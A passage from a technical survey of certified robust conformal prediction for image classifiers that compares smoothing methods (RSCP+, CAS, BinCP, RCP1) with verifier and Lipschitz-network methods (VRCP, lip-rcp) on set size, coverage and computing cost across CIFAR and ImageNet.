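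On CIFAR-10 without the finite-sample correction, raising the threshold to allow for the attack enlarged the sets from 1.482 to 2.108 labels with HPS and from 1.468 to 1.779 with PTT. PTT's sets were therefore smaller almost entirely because they grew less when the threshold was raised. Yan and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which PTT makes the sets larger, though they never saw this on real images.

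*Robust conformal training* (RCT) retrains the last layer of the network to produce small prediction sets. It splits each training batch into calibration and prediction parts and runs a smooth approximation of RSCP on them, with eight noisy copies per image. The training loss penalises sets that omit the true label or are too large. A similar earlier training method without noise increased the size of RSCP's sets on CIFAR-10 from 2.108 to 3.501 labels.

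The table lists the average set sizes with HPS. Yan and colleagues measured the uncorrected figures on images attacked with SmoothAdv, the attack on averaged scores.

| Method | Finite-sample correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | no | 2.108 | 14.30 | 16.64 |
| RSCP with PTT | no | 1.779 | 10.78 | 8.52 |
| RSCP+ | yes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | yes | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
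| RSCP+ with PTT and RCT | yes | 2.294 | 18.30 | not tested |

RCT helped on CIFAR-100 and did nothing on CIFAR-10. With APS, it even enlarged the CIFAR-10 sets slightly, from 2.685 labels to 2.824.

With Hoeffding's inequality, PTT and HPS still returned all 1,000 labels on ImageNet. To reach the figure of 59.12, Yan and colleagues replaced it for the attacked image with Bernstein's inequality, which uses the observed variance of the noisy scores and gives a tighter bound when the scores are similar across copies. For a wrong label that scores 1 on all 256 copies, this reduces the allowance from 0.116 to 0.070 and raises the threshold at which the label enters the prediction set from 0.64 to 0.72. The defender can't use Bernstein's inequality for the clean test image because its noisy copies aren't available.

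Even so, the average set size of 59.12 has a standard deviation of 135.87 over 50 random splits. Yan and colleagues attribute the spread to trivial predictions. Both figures are consistent with one split returning all 1,000 labels and the other 49 averaging about 40. A slightly higher threshold in that one split would be enough to push the cut-off past the highest scores.

### Set size falls as the number of copies rises

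Yan and colleagues repeated the corrected experiment, using PTT and HPS, with different numbers of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | – | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.094 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.954 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.867 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 1.816 | – | – |

On ImageNet, using four times as many noisy copies of each image cut the average prediction set from 59.12 labels to 10.34, with no change to the network, the score or the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, 4,096 copies brought the average to within 0.04 labels of the uncorrected 1.779. An experimenter with enough computing power to use more copies can therefore nearly eliminate the increase in set size that comes with a valid proof.

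The correction also changes which σ is best. For RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein's inequality on CIFAR-10, at the same budget of 0.125 and the same four values of σ, the sets averaged 3.341, 2.152, 2.916 and 4.663 labels. The smallest σ, 0.125, was best for uncorrected RSCP, but here it produces larger sets than 0.25 or 0.5. At that σ, ε/σ is 1, and the attack allowance multiplies the effect of any estimation error.

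Because of these results, RSCP's set sizes in any earlier comparison can't be read as sizes of certified sets. Its published sizes of about two labels on CIFAR-10 are still valid for a method that kept its coverage under the attacks tried. A table that lists RSCP at 2.108 and RSCP+ at 2.294 makes RSCP look better, although only RSCP+ has a working proof.

Yan and colleagues found that RSCP returns every label once corrected, but they used 256 copies and a particular way of bounding the error. By the calculation above, the same procedure with 10,000 copies would return every label only if the threshold exceeded 0.92.

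### CAS uses the whole distribution of scores

The inequality behind RSCP uses only the average of the noisy scores. The worst function with that average takes only the values 0 and 1, and real scores are often very different. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) gets a tighter limit by using the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the noisy scores. The method is called CAS, short for CDF-aware sets.

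CAS picks cut points between 0 and 1 and measures the fraction of noisy copies that score at or below each one. An attack can lower a fraction q to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), by the same argument as before. CAS then computes the highest average score that these lowered fractions allow.

Suppose that half of an image's noisy copies score between 0.5 and 0.6, the other half score between 0.6 and 0.7, and the average is 0.60. With ε/σ = 0.5, the bound based on the average alone allows an attack to raise the score to 0.77. CAS also uses the distribution of the scores. Half of the copies score at most 0.6, and an attack can reduce this share to no less than 31%. No copy scores above 0.7, and an attack cannot change that. The average under attack is therefore at most 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.7, or about 0.67.

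PTT also reduces the slack in the bound based on the average, by pushing the noisy scores towards 0 and 1, where that bound is nearly exact. Using the full distribution, as CAS does, would then add little, so the gains from PTT and CAS probably aren't additive.

CAS also computes its bounds on the calibration images instead of the test images. For each calibration image, the defender computes the worst-case score of the true label, then sets the threshold from these raised scores. This avoids bounding the score of every label for each new image, which would take 1,000 bounds per image on ImageNet. The method is valid because the clean test image's worst-case score is exchangeable with the calibration images' worst-case scores, and the attacked image can't score higher than that worst case.

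In the main experiments, with 10,000 copies per image, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at every certified radius (the budget up to which the guarantee holds). The advantage grew with the radius, and on ImageNet the sets were as little as a half or a third of the size of RSCP's. Zargarbashi and colleagues left the finite-sample correction out of CAS in these runs because RSCP had none, so the comparison is even-handed, but neither method's certificates were valid.

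When they added the correction in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, RSCP's sets grew to nearly all ten labels at large radii, while those of CAS stayed small. CAS has its own weakness, because it must estimate a whole distribution. With 2,000 copies and a failure probability of one in 10,000, the standard bound leaves each fraction uncertain by about 5 percentage points. In the example above, the bound would allow one copy in twenty to score as high as 1, and an attack with ε/σ = 0.5 could raise that fraction to one in eight.

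Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later found that CAS returned all 1,000 labels on ImageNet with 2,000 noisy copies, a 90% coverage target and the correction in place. They had to lower the target to 85% to make a meaningful comparison.

### BinCP counts copies instead of averaging them

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, discards most of the information that CAS collects. It records only whether each noisy copy's score is at or below a cut-off, and includes a label in the set if a large enough fraction of the copies pass.

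For calibration, the defender fixes that fraction, for example at 60%, and chooses the cut-off so that the true label passes on at least 60% of the copies for 90% of the calibration images (with the usual adjustment for n + 1). An attack can lower a pass rate of 60% to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − ε/σ)

which is about 40% when ε/σ is 0.5. To allow for the attack, the defender keeps the cut-off and requires only 40% of the copies to pass. This calculation needs doing once, whereas CAS needs a bound for every calibration image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that bounding the pass rate of each image separately would give exactly the same sets.

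The main gain comes from a tighter bound on the finite-sample error. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, which has an exact confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If a wrong label fails on all 150 noisy copies, and the bound is allowed a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, the Clopper–Pearson interval puts the true pass rate below 7.4%, while Hoeffding's inequality only puts it below 19.6%. A prediction set has to exclude the wrong labels that nearly always fail, and on ImageNet there are hundreds of them per image.

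BinCP gave small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 noisy copies, while the corrected version of CAS deteriorated with fewer than about 2,000. Without the correction, the two methods gave similar set sizes on ImageNet. The binary count's advantage is therefore that it is easier to estimate, not that it places a much tighter limit on the attacker.

The binary form also removes the requirement that the score lie between 0 and 1, so BinCP can use the network's raw outputs, although these gave no smaller sets than its probabilities. For attacks in the ℓ1 norm, it also allows a special noise scheme in which the defender computes the pass rate exactly from a limited set of noise patterns. No correction is then needed, and the sets were clearly smaller than with Gaussian noise at the same ℓ1 radii.

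RSCP+ with PTT and BinCP are more alike than their descriptions suggest, because PTT's steep curve already turns most noisy scores into nearly pass or fail values. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP beats RSCP+ in their own tests, but the set sizes published in separate papers are close. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein's inequality averaged 2.15 labels with 256 copies at a budget of 0.125, and BinCP averaged about 2.3 with 200 copies at 0.12. These figures don't establish which method is better, because Yan and colleagues used 4,750 calibration images plus 500 for the ranking step, while the BinCP result used roughly 200.

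### RCP1 uses one noisy copy

Methods that average or count must run the network many times for each image. In *One Sample is Enough*, Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this to a single run with RCP1. This method adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then applies ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target.

The target comes from the same inequality, this time applied to the coverage probability instead of the score. Consider one clean test image, and let c be the probability, over the noise, that its set contains the true label. An attack can lower c to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ). To have 90% left after an attack with ε/σ = 0.5, the defender needs

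Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5) ≈ 96.3%

and calibrates for that.

Conformal prediction fixes only the average of c over images, so some images will have a higher c than others. Suppose two images have c = 1 and c = 0.8, an average of 0.9. The attack can't reduce the 1 but can reduce the 0.8 to 0.63, which lowers the average to 0.82. If both images had c = 0.9, the attack could reduce both to 0.78. Uneven coverage therefore leaves a higher average after the attack here, and the formula's value at the average c is a safe lower limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove this in general by showing that the formula is convex in c.

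RCP1 does not estimate averages, so it needs no finite-sample correction. On clean CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.12, the formula gives a target coverage of 96.1%, which matches the measured coverage.

The table compares average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet with σ = 0.25 and a 90% coverage target. The BinCP sizes are calculated from the differences that Zargarbashi and colleagues report between the two methods.

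| Method | Copies | Radius 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10 |
| BinCP | 50 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BinCP | 100 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 10 |
| BinCP | 150 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| BinCP | 200 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

At small radii, RCP1's single noisy copy does about as well as 100 to 150 copies. At a radius of 0.25, BinCP with 100 copies is already better. Zargarbashi and colleagues don't expect RCP1 to be the better method when computing is unlimited.

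The small calibration set, rather than the noise, probably explains why RCP1's sets grew to all ten labels at a radius of 0.37. At that radius the formula requires 99.7% coverage, and the threshold is finite only with about 350 or more calibration images. The experiment used about 205 (a tenth of 2,048), so the threshold was infinite. More calibration images would have given a smaller set. With σ = 0.5, the required coverage is lower, and RCP1 averaged 4.5 labels at the same radius. At 0.06, however, the stronger noise enlarged its sets from 2.2 labels to 2.7.

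On ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 trained with noise, RCP1's prediction sets averaged 34 labels at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.5. With a similar model, RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein's inequality averaged 59.12 labels using 256 noisy copies of each image and 19.68 using 512, so it needed between 256 and 512 copies to match RCP1. With a large pipeline that removes the noise before classifying the image, RCP1 processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours.

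### What it means to average over the noise

RSCP+, CAS and BinCP protect each image individually. If the true label qualifies for the set on the clean image, no attack within the budget can remove it, apart from a small chance of estimation error. RCP1 guarantees only that, over many images and fresh draws of noise, at least 90% of the sets contain the true label, so an attack may remove the label from sets that would have contained it.

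Both kinds of method meet a 90% target for robust coverage if the probability is taken over the random noise as well as the data. RCP1's prediction sets vary much more between runs than those of the other kind, so an attacker who can resubmit the same image until the true label drops out of the set is more likely to succeed. The guarantee applies to each submission separately, not to the worst result from, say, twenty submissions. Reusing the same noise would not solve this, because the guarantee requires fresh noise each time.

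In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues later made a similar trade for classifiers that return one label instead of a set. The usual certificate for a single label needs about 2,000 noisy copies per image. They replace it with a *proxy certificate*, which accepts or rejects a prediction after one run of the network. A calibration step limits how often, over future images, the proxy accepts a prediction that an attack has changed. They set this limit at 5%.

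On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, 70.06% of the images passed the usual certificate, which used 1,950 copies plus 50 to choose the label. The proxy used one copy, plus the same 50 for the label, and 56.11% passed. Running the full certificate only on images that failed the proxy raised the share to 72.35%, with an average of 829 copies. This is higher than 70.06% because some images pass the proxy but would fail the full certificate, and some of those passes may be wrong.

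Zargarbashi and colleagues call their guarantee *marginal* because it limits the error rate over many images, and the usual one *pointwise* because it holds for each certified image. They say the two are not directly comparable. Approval rates also can't be compared with prediction set sizes, because an approved label may have been wrong from the start.

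## Guarantees obtained by bounding the network

Smoothing proofs treat the network as a black box, so they need noise and usually many runs per image. The alternative uses the network's weights to bound how far a change within the attack budget can move its outputs. This involves no sampling, so the proof needs no finite-sample correction. Researchers either analyse an existing network with a program called a verifier or train a network whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes.

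### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A verifier takes a network, an image and a perturbation budget, and returns lower and upper bounds on each output that hold for every image within the budget. The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network layer by layer. They use the range of each pixel value to compute the smallest and largest possible value of each sum in the first layer, which give the ranges for the next layer.

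Such limits are valid but often far too wide, because the calculation ignores how the units depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units both equal x, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges has to include the case where one unit is 0.6 and the other is 0.4, so it returns limits of −0.2 and 0.2.

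A widely used verifier called CROWN reduces this problem by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the input instead of plain numbers. In the example, both lines are x, so their difference is exactly 0. CROWN loses precision at the ReLU, the step in most image networks that replaces negative values with 0. When a unit's value z may be negative or positive, CROWN encloses the ReLU's bent graph between two lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. These errors build up over the layers, so deeper networks get looser limits. Exact verifiers exist but are too slow for large networks.

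Limits on a label's probability also limit its HPS score. The score is at least 1 minus the upper limit on the probability and at most 1 minus the lower limit.

### VRCP at test time and at calibration time

Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues built these limits into conformal prediction in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024). Their method, VRCP, has two variants.

VRCP-I (robust inference) calibrates on clean images as usual to obtain a threshold τ. For each test image, the verifier computes a lower bound on every label's score over all images within the attack budget of that image. The prediction set includes every label whose lower bound is at most τ.

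The proof relies on the clean image being within the budget of the attacked one, so the lower limit on the true label's score is no higher than that label's score on the clean image. The clean score is at most τ with a probability of at least 90%, and whenever it is, the prediction set includes the true label.

In the three-label example from the first section, the attack lowered the true label's probability from 0.55 to 0.30 and raised its score to 0.70, above the threshold of 0.60. Suppose the verifier shows that the network gives this label a probability of at most 0.58 on every image within the attack budget of the attacked one. The lower limit on the label's score is then 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the label is back in the set.

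VRCP-C, for robust calibration, runs the verifier on the calibration images instead. It computes an upper bound on each true label's score over all images within the budget, and sets the threshold from these bounds. Test images get their ordinary scores. CAS raises its calibration scores in the same way, and the same proof applies to both methods. The true label's score on an attacked test image can't exceed the upper bound for the clean version, and that bound is exchangeable with the calibration images' bounds.

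VRCP-C verifies each calibration image once and adds no work at test time. VRCP-I verifies every test image, but the user can choose a different budget for each one without recalibrating. Both variants work for any norm that the verifier supports.

Jeary and colleagues verified small networks, and the computation was still slow. Computing the limits took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and about 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100, where verifying 4,500 calibration images took around nine hours. Computing smoothed scores took about 0.09 seconds per image on both datasets. Verification was slightly faster than smoothing only on TinyImageNet (0.2 seconds against 0.24), where they used plain CROWN instead of a slower version with tighter limits.

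### VRCP's results

Jeary and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each dataset, with two to four convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. Accuracy on clean test images was 76.52% on CIFAR-10, 55.73% on CIFAR-100 and 29.65% on TinyImageNet. They calibrated on 4,500 clean images and attacked 5,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD. The ℓ2 budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two, and the coverage target was 90%. The results are averages over 50 random splits:

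| Method | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 set size | CIFAR-100 coverage | CIFAR-100 set size | TinyImageNet coverage | TinyImageNet set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.72 | 89.0% | 6.70 | 88.6% | 38.20 |
| RSCP+ | 100% | 10 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3% | 8.36 | 92.5% | 26.38 | 93.1% | 90.64 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6% | 4.45 | 97.1% | 22.53 | 95.8% | 72.49 |
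| VRCP-C | 99.5% | 5.02 | 98.3% | 23.68 | 96.5% | 77.76 |

The budgets are about a quarter and a sixth of the usual 0.125, and PGD attacks at these budgets lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by only one or two points. To protect against that loss, VRCP-I made the prediction sets 1.9 to 3.4 times as large. PGD may not have found the worst attack, but VRCP's coverage of 96% to 99% suggests that much of the enlargement was unnecessary.

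An ℓ∞ experiment on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness step), supports the same conclusion. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 87.2%, slightly lower than under the ℓ2 attack. Yet VRCP-I's sets averaged 2.26 labels, half as many as under ℓ2, with 94.7% coverage. VRCP-C's sets averaged 2.34 labels, with 93.1% coverage.

The verifier's bounds are probably much looser for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞, because it bounds each convolutional unit as if the attacker had used the whole perturbation budget on the small patch of the image that the unit sees. An ℓ∞ attacker can make the largest allowed change in every patch at once, but an ℓ2 attacker who uses the whole budget on one patch cannot change the rest of the image.

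### How the smoothing baselines for VRCP were run

Jeary and colleagues ran RSCP+ on the same networks as VRCP, with σ = 2ε and 1,024 noisy copies per image, four times as many as in Yan and colleagues' main experiments. But the networks had not been trained on noisy images, and Jeary and colleagues left out RCT, the retraining step, because they assume the classifier is given. CAS was too recent for them to include.

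RSCP+ without PTT is a weak baseline, since Yan and colleagues had already reported that it returned every label in their tests. RSCP+ with PTT is the baseline that matters, but its averages are hard to interpret because, as Jeary and colleagues note, it gave reasonable sets in some splits and every label in others.

Their averages and 95% confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how often each outcome occurred, if we assume that the splits without full sets all gave similar sizes:

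| Dataset | Published average | Splits with full sets (estimate) | Average in the other splits (estimate) | VRCP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.36 | 37 of 50 | 3.5 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.38 | 9 of 50 | 10 | 22.53 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.64 | 15 of 50 | 44 | 72.49 |

The estimate doesn't use the published coverage figures, but they fit it well. They imply coverage of about 93%, 91% and 90% in the splits without full sets.

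On this reading, smoothing gave smaller sets than VRCP-I on all three datasets whenever it didn't fail completely, even on networks trained without noise. The failures matter because a user can't keep redrawing the calibration set until the result looks good. But they come from the finite-sample correction and would be rarer with more noisy copies.

Smoothing did better still with networks trained on noise. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 and with 1,024 copies, Yan and colleagues' sets averaged 1.95 labels on CIFAR-10 and 12.43 on CIFAR-100. These sets were about half the size of VRCP-I's, even though the budget was four times as large on CIFAR-10 and six times as large on CIFAR-100. Their ResNets were also much larger than the networks VRCP used, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the two bounds, but it does show that VRCP's advantage in the published table depends on the choice of network.

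### Networks whose outputs change slowly

A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x̃ − x‖

If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, an attacker who changes the image by 0.03 can change any output by at most 0.03. This limit is the same for every image, so no verifier is needed.

For an ordinary network, finding the smallest valid L is computationally intractable. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L, but usually one too large to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the smallest valid L is 1, but the product of the two stretches is 4. Over dozens of layers, the overestimate becomes enormous.

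Lipschitz networks avoid this by constraining the layers during training. Each layer's weights are kept close to *orthogonal*, so the layer preserves lengths. The product of the stretches is then 1, which is close to the true value. In their ImageNet network, Massena and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a step that sorts pairs of values, which also preserves lengths. After training, the weights can be exported as those of a normal network, so running it takes no extra time.

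*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that smoothing is also a Lipschitz constraint, with L equal to 1/σ, which matches RSCP's allowance of ε/σ. Smoothing imposes this constraint on any network by adding noise at test time, whereas a Lipschitz network has the constraint built in.

### lip-rcp: one run per image

Massena and colleagues' method, lip-rcp, uses a score based on a single output:

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b) / T)

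where f_y is the network's output for label y, the sigmoid is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and b and T set its position and steepness. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so with a 1-Lipschitz network the score changes by at most ε/(4T). The defender calibrates as usual and raises the threshold by that amount. Subtracting the same amount from every test score would give identical sets, so there is no need for separate test-time and calibration-time variants.

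Massena and colleagues also give a tighter version that applies the limit before the sigmoid. If ordinary calibration amounts to requiring an output of at least 0.40, the robust set at a budget of 0.03 includes every label with an output of at least 0.37. In this version b and T have no effect on the sets, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the outputs.

Softmax, the usual way to turn outputs into probabilities, suits the method less well than a sigmoid. Each softmax probability depends on every output, so the guarantee must cover an attacker who moves all the outputs in the worst direction at once. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.03, prediction sets averaged 2.38 labels with the softmax score and 1.72 with the sigmoid score, and coverage was about 95% for both.

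Massena and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz versions of ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, following VRCP's protocol, including its calibration and test set sizes. The constraints increased training time by 9.6% on TinyImageNet. On all three datasets, lip-rcp produced smaller prediction sets than VRCP and the smoothing methods, with coverage closer to 90%. The Lipschitz limits also bound how far ordinary conformal prediction's coverage can fall under attack.

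On ImageNet, with a larger 1-Lipschitz network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, lip-rcp's sets averaged 111 labels, with 97.4% coverage, and took 0.012 seconds per image. ImageNet is the largest dataset in these papers on which anyone has used a network-bounding method for robust conformal prediction, and VRCP couldn't run on it. A set of 111 labels is large for such a small budget. The rise in coverage from 90% to 97.4% shows that many true labels lie just short of the threshold, so even a tiny allowance lets in many labels, both correct and incorrect.

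The prediction sets are large partly because a network whose outputs must change slowly has trouble separating similar images of different classes. One of Massena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 72.6% of clean images correctly, and its sets averaged 2.07 labels before any allowance for attacks. The method covers only the ℓ2 norm, and it excludes standard transformers because their attention layers have no global Lipschitz bound.

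### lip-rcp against smoothing on ImageNet

Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS on ImageNet. CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.92 seconds per image, about 660 times as long as lip-rcp. Because CAS was slow, they ran it on only 500 images, 200 of them for calibration. When lip-rcp was also limited to 500 images, its sets averaged 118.5 labels, so the small sample doesn't explain the difference in set size.

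The other settings used for CAS matter more. It was run with 1,024 noisy copies, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that even 2,000 give full sets, which contain every class, on ImageNet at a 90% target. The noise level was fixed at 2ε (0.04), and the ResNet-50 had standard training, not training on noise. Massena and colleagues defend the standard training by noting that a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network also gave full sets, but that test used just 64 copies. BinCP came out too late to be a baseline.

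Results from other papers show how well smoothing can do on ImageNet with suitable networks:

| Method | Network | ℓ2 budget | Runs per image | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz | 0.02 | 1 | 111 |
| CAS | ResNet-50, standard training | 0.02 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| RCP1 | ResNet-50, trained on noise | 0.06 | 1 | 14 |
| RCP1 | ResNet-50, trained on noise | 0.50 | 1 | 98 |
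| RSCP+ with PTT | ResNet-50, trained on noise | 0.25 | 1,024 | 10 |

The RCP1 figures come from Zargarbashi and colleagues' *One Sample is Enough*. With a single run per image, RCP1 gave slightly smaller sets than lip-rcp at 25 times the budget. RCP1's guarantee holds only on average over the noise, but RSCP+ doesn't have this limitation and gave even smaller sets. The claim that lip-rcp outperforms smoothing on ImageNet therefore holds only against the CAS baseline as Massena and colleagues ran it.

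Zargarbashi and colleagues ran their own comparison on CIFAR-10, at the small budgets that VRCP and lip-rcp use, and found that RCP1 produced smaller sets. This comparison is uneven too, but it favors RCP1. They ran RCP1 on a diffusion model that removes noise, followed by a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy on clean images, and compared the results with figures copied from the VRCP and lip-rcp papers. VRCP's network had an accuracy of 76.52%, and an advantage of more than 20 points would shrink the sets under almost any method.

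### Both kinds of bound on the same network

Running both methods on one network removes the difference in accuracy. Massena and colleagues did this in a supplementary experiment on CIFAR-10, with a 1-Lipschitz network of 10.7 million weights and a budget of 0.03:

| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 92.83% | 1.889 | 10 seconds |
| CAS, 1,024 copies | 94.60% | 2.302 | 2,615 seconds |
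| VRCP with CROWN | ran out of memory | – | – |

The gap of 0.4 labels favours lip-rcp but is tiny compared with the ImageNet result. Massena and colleagues didn't tune the noise for CAS and acknowledge that doing so might have improved its sets. The network also suits lip-rcp, because smoothing makes no use of the network's Lipschitz limit.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar test for networks that label every pixel of an image, and measures the share of pixels proved correct. When both methods used the same Lipschitz network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower on small pictures of pets. When each method had its own network, smoothing could beat the bound with only 120 copies, mostly because its unconstrained network was more accurate, not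 because its own bound was tighter.

The same explanation fits the conformal results. Lipschitz bounds do well when both methods share a Lipschitz network, and smoothing does well when it can use a network trained for noise. Certificates for single labels on ImageNet show a similar gap. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that a network-bounding method correctly classifies and certifies 35.0% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, compared with 56.08% for smoothing with 2,000 runs per image. They took the 35.0% figure from another paper that used a different architecture, and they warn that it isn't directly comparable with their own proxy certificate.

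None of these papers compares lip-rcp with a tuned smoothing method on the same calibration images and budgets, using a network trained for each method. The most informative comparison would pair lip-rcp with RCP1, since both need one run per image, and add BinCP to show how much extra computation helps. It would also report each network's ordinary set size on clean images. The increase from that size to the robust set size would show how much each bound adds, separately from the network's accuracy.

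## The network, score, data and computing budget behind each result

Published coverage figures and set sizes depend on many choices besides the conformal method. The table below lists those choices for ten papers, including nine covered in earlier sections. The tenth, *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023), introduced aPRCP, which aims to keep coverage at the target under random changes to an image, not under every possible change.

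aPRCP makes 128 randomly changed copies of each calibration image, all within the attack budget, and scores the true label on each copy. It takes a high quantile of each image's scores, then sets the threshold at a high quantile of those values across images. For a 90% target, the threshold could cover about 94.7% of the random changes for each of 95% of images, since 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the changes that the threshold misses.

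All ten papers used CIFAR-10, so the table gives their settings for that dataset. "Proof" means that the coverage relies on a certificate. The passes column shows how many times the network runs for each calibration image and each test image.

| Source and method | Other datasets | Network and training | Score | Norm and budget | Attack | Calibration images | Passes (calibration / test) | Comparable |
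|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues, ordinary | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-110, clean images | HPS, APS | ℓ2, 0.125 | PGD | 5,000 clean | 1 / 1 | – |
| Gendler and colleagues, RSCP | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-110, noisy images | HPS, APS | ℓ2, 0.125 | SmoothAdv | 5,000 clean | 256 / 256 | A |
| Yan and colleagues, RSCP+ with PTT | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-110, noisy images | HPS, APS | ℓ2, 0.125 | proof | 4,750 clean, plus 500 | 256 / 256 | A |
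| Ghosh and colleagues, aPRCP | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-110, noisy images | HPS, APS | ℓ2, 0.125 | SmoothAdv | clean, with random changes | 128 / 1 | – |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, CAS | ImageNet | ResNet, noisy images | HPS, APS | ℓ2, several | proof | clean | 10,000 / 10,000 | – |
| Jeary and colleagues, VRCP | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | small convolutional network, no noise | HPS | ℓ2, 0.03 | proof, PGD | 4,500 clean | 1 / 1, plus verifier | B |
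| Massena and colleagues, lip-rcp | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ImageNet | 1-Lipschitz ResNeXt | sigmoid | ℓ2, 0.03 | proof | 4,500 clean | 1 / 1 | B |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, BinCP | ImageNet | ResNet, noisy images | HPS | ℓ2, 0.06 to 0.37 | proof | about 205 clean | 150 / 150 | C |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, RCP1 | ImageNet | ResNet, noisy images | HPS | ℓ2, 0.06 to 0.37 | proof, SmoothAdv | about 205 clean | 1 / 1 | C |
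| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, attacked images | APS | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack, PGD | 2,000 attacked | 1 / 1 | – |
| Bao and colleagues, OPSA | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, attacked images | HPS type | ℓ∞, 8/255 | OPSA, PGD and others | 2,000 attacked | 1 / 1 | – |

Readers can compare rows that share a letter. The C rows describe the RCP1 paper's comparison of two methods on one network, so the difference between their results comes from the method. The A rows share networks, noise level, budget and nearly all their images, but RSCP's set sizes lack the finite-sample correction. The B rows share a budget and the numbers of calibration and test images but use different networks, so they compare whole systems rather than methods alone.

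The last two rows are not comparable because the two papers used different networks and scores. Both papers trained a network with TRADES, attacked the calibration and test images with PGD at 8/255, and calibrated on 2,000 images. On CIFAR-100, the sets of Liu and colleagues averaged 27.60 labels with APS, and those of Bao and colleagues averaged about 32 with HPS. APS usually gives larger sets than HPS, so the networks are a more likely cause of this difference than the scores. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 62.83% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 51.55% for Bao and colleagues' ResNet-34.

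### Networks trained on clean images and on noisy ones

The best-known comparison in the field changes both the network and the score. Gendler and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on a ResNet-110 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its coverage under attack was 27.27%. They ran the noise-averaged score on a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images, and coverage under attack was 86.78% with the usual threshold, which was not raised to allow for the attack. They also changed the attack from PGD to SmoothAdv, but each attack suits the score it targets.

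Noisy training alone makes a network much harder to attack. The table gives the accuracy Gendler and colleagues measured at an attack budget of 0.125 for different amounts of training noise. For the networks trained with noise, they also added noise of the same strength to each test image.

| Test images | No training noise | σ = 0.0625 | σ = 0.125 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
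| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.94% | 87.13% | 81.69% | 75.19% | 63.84% | 47.99% |
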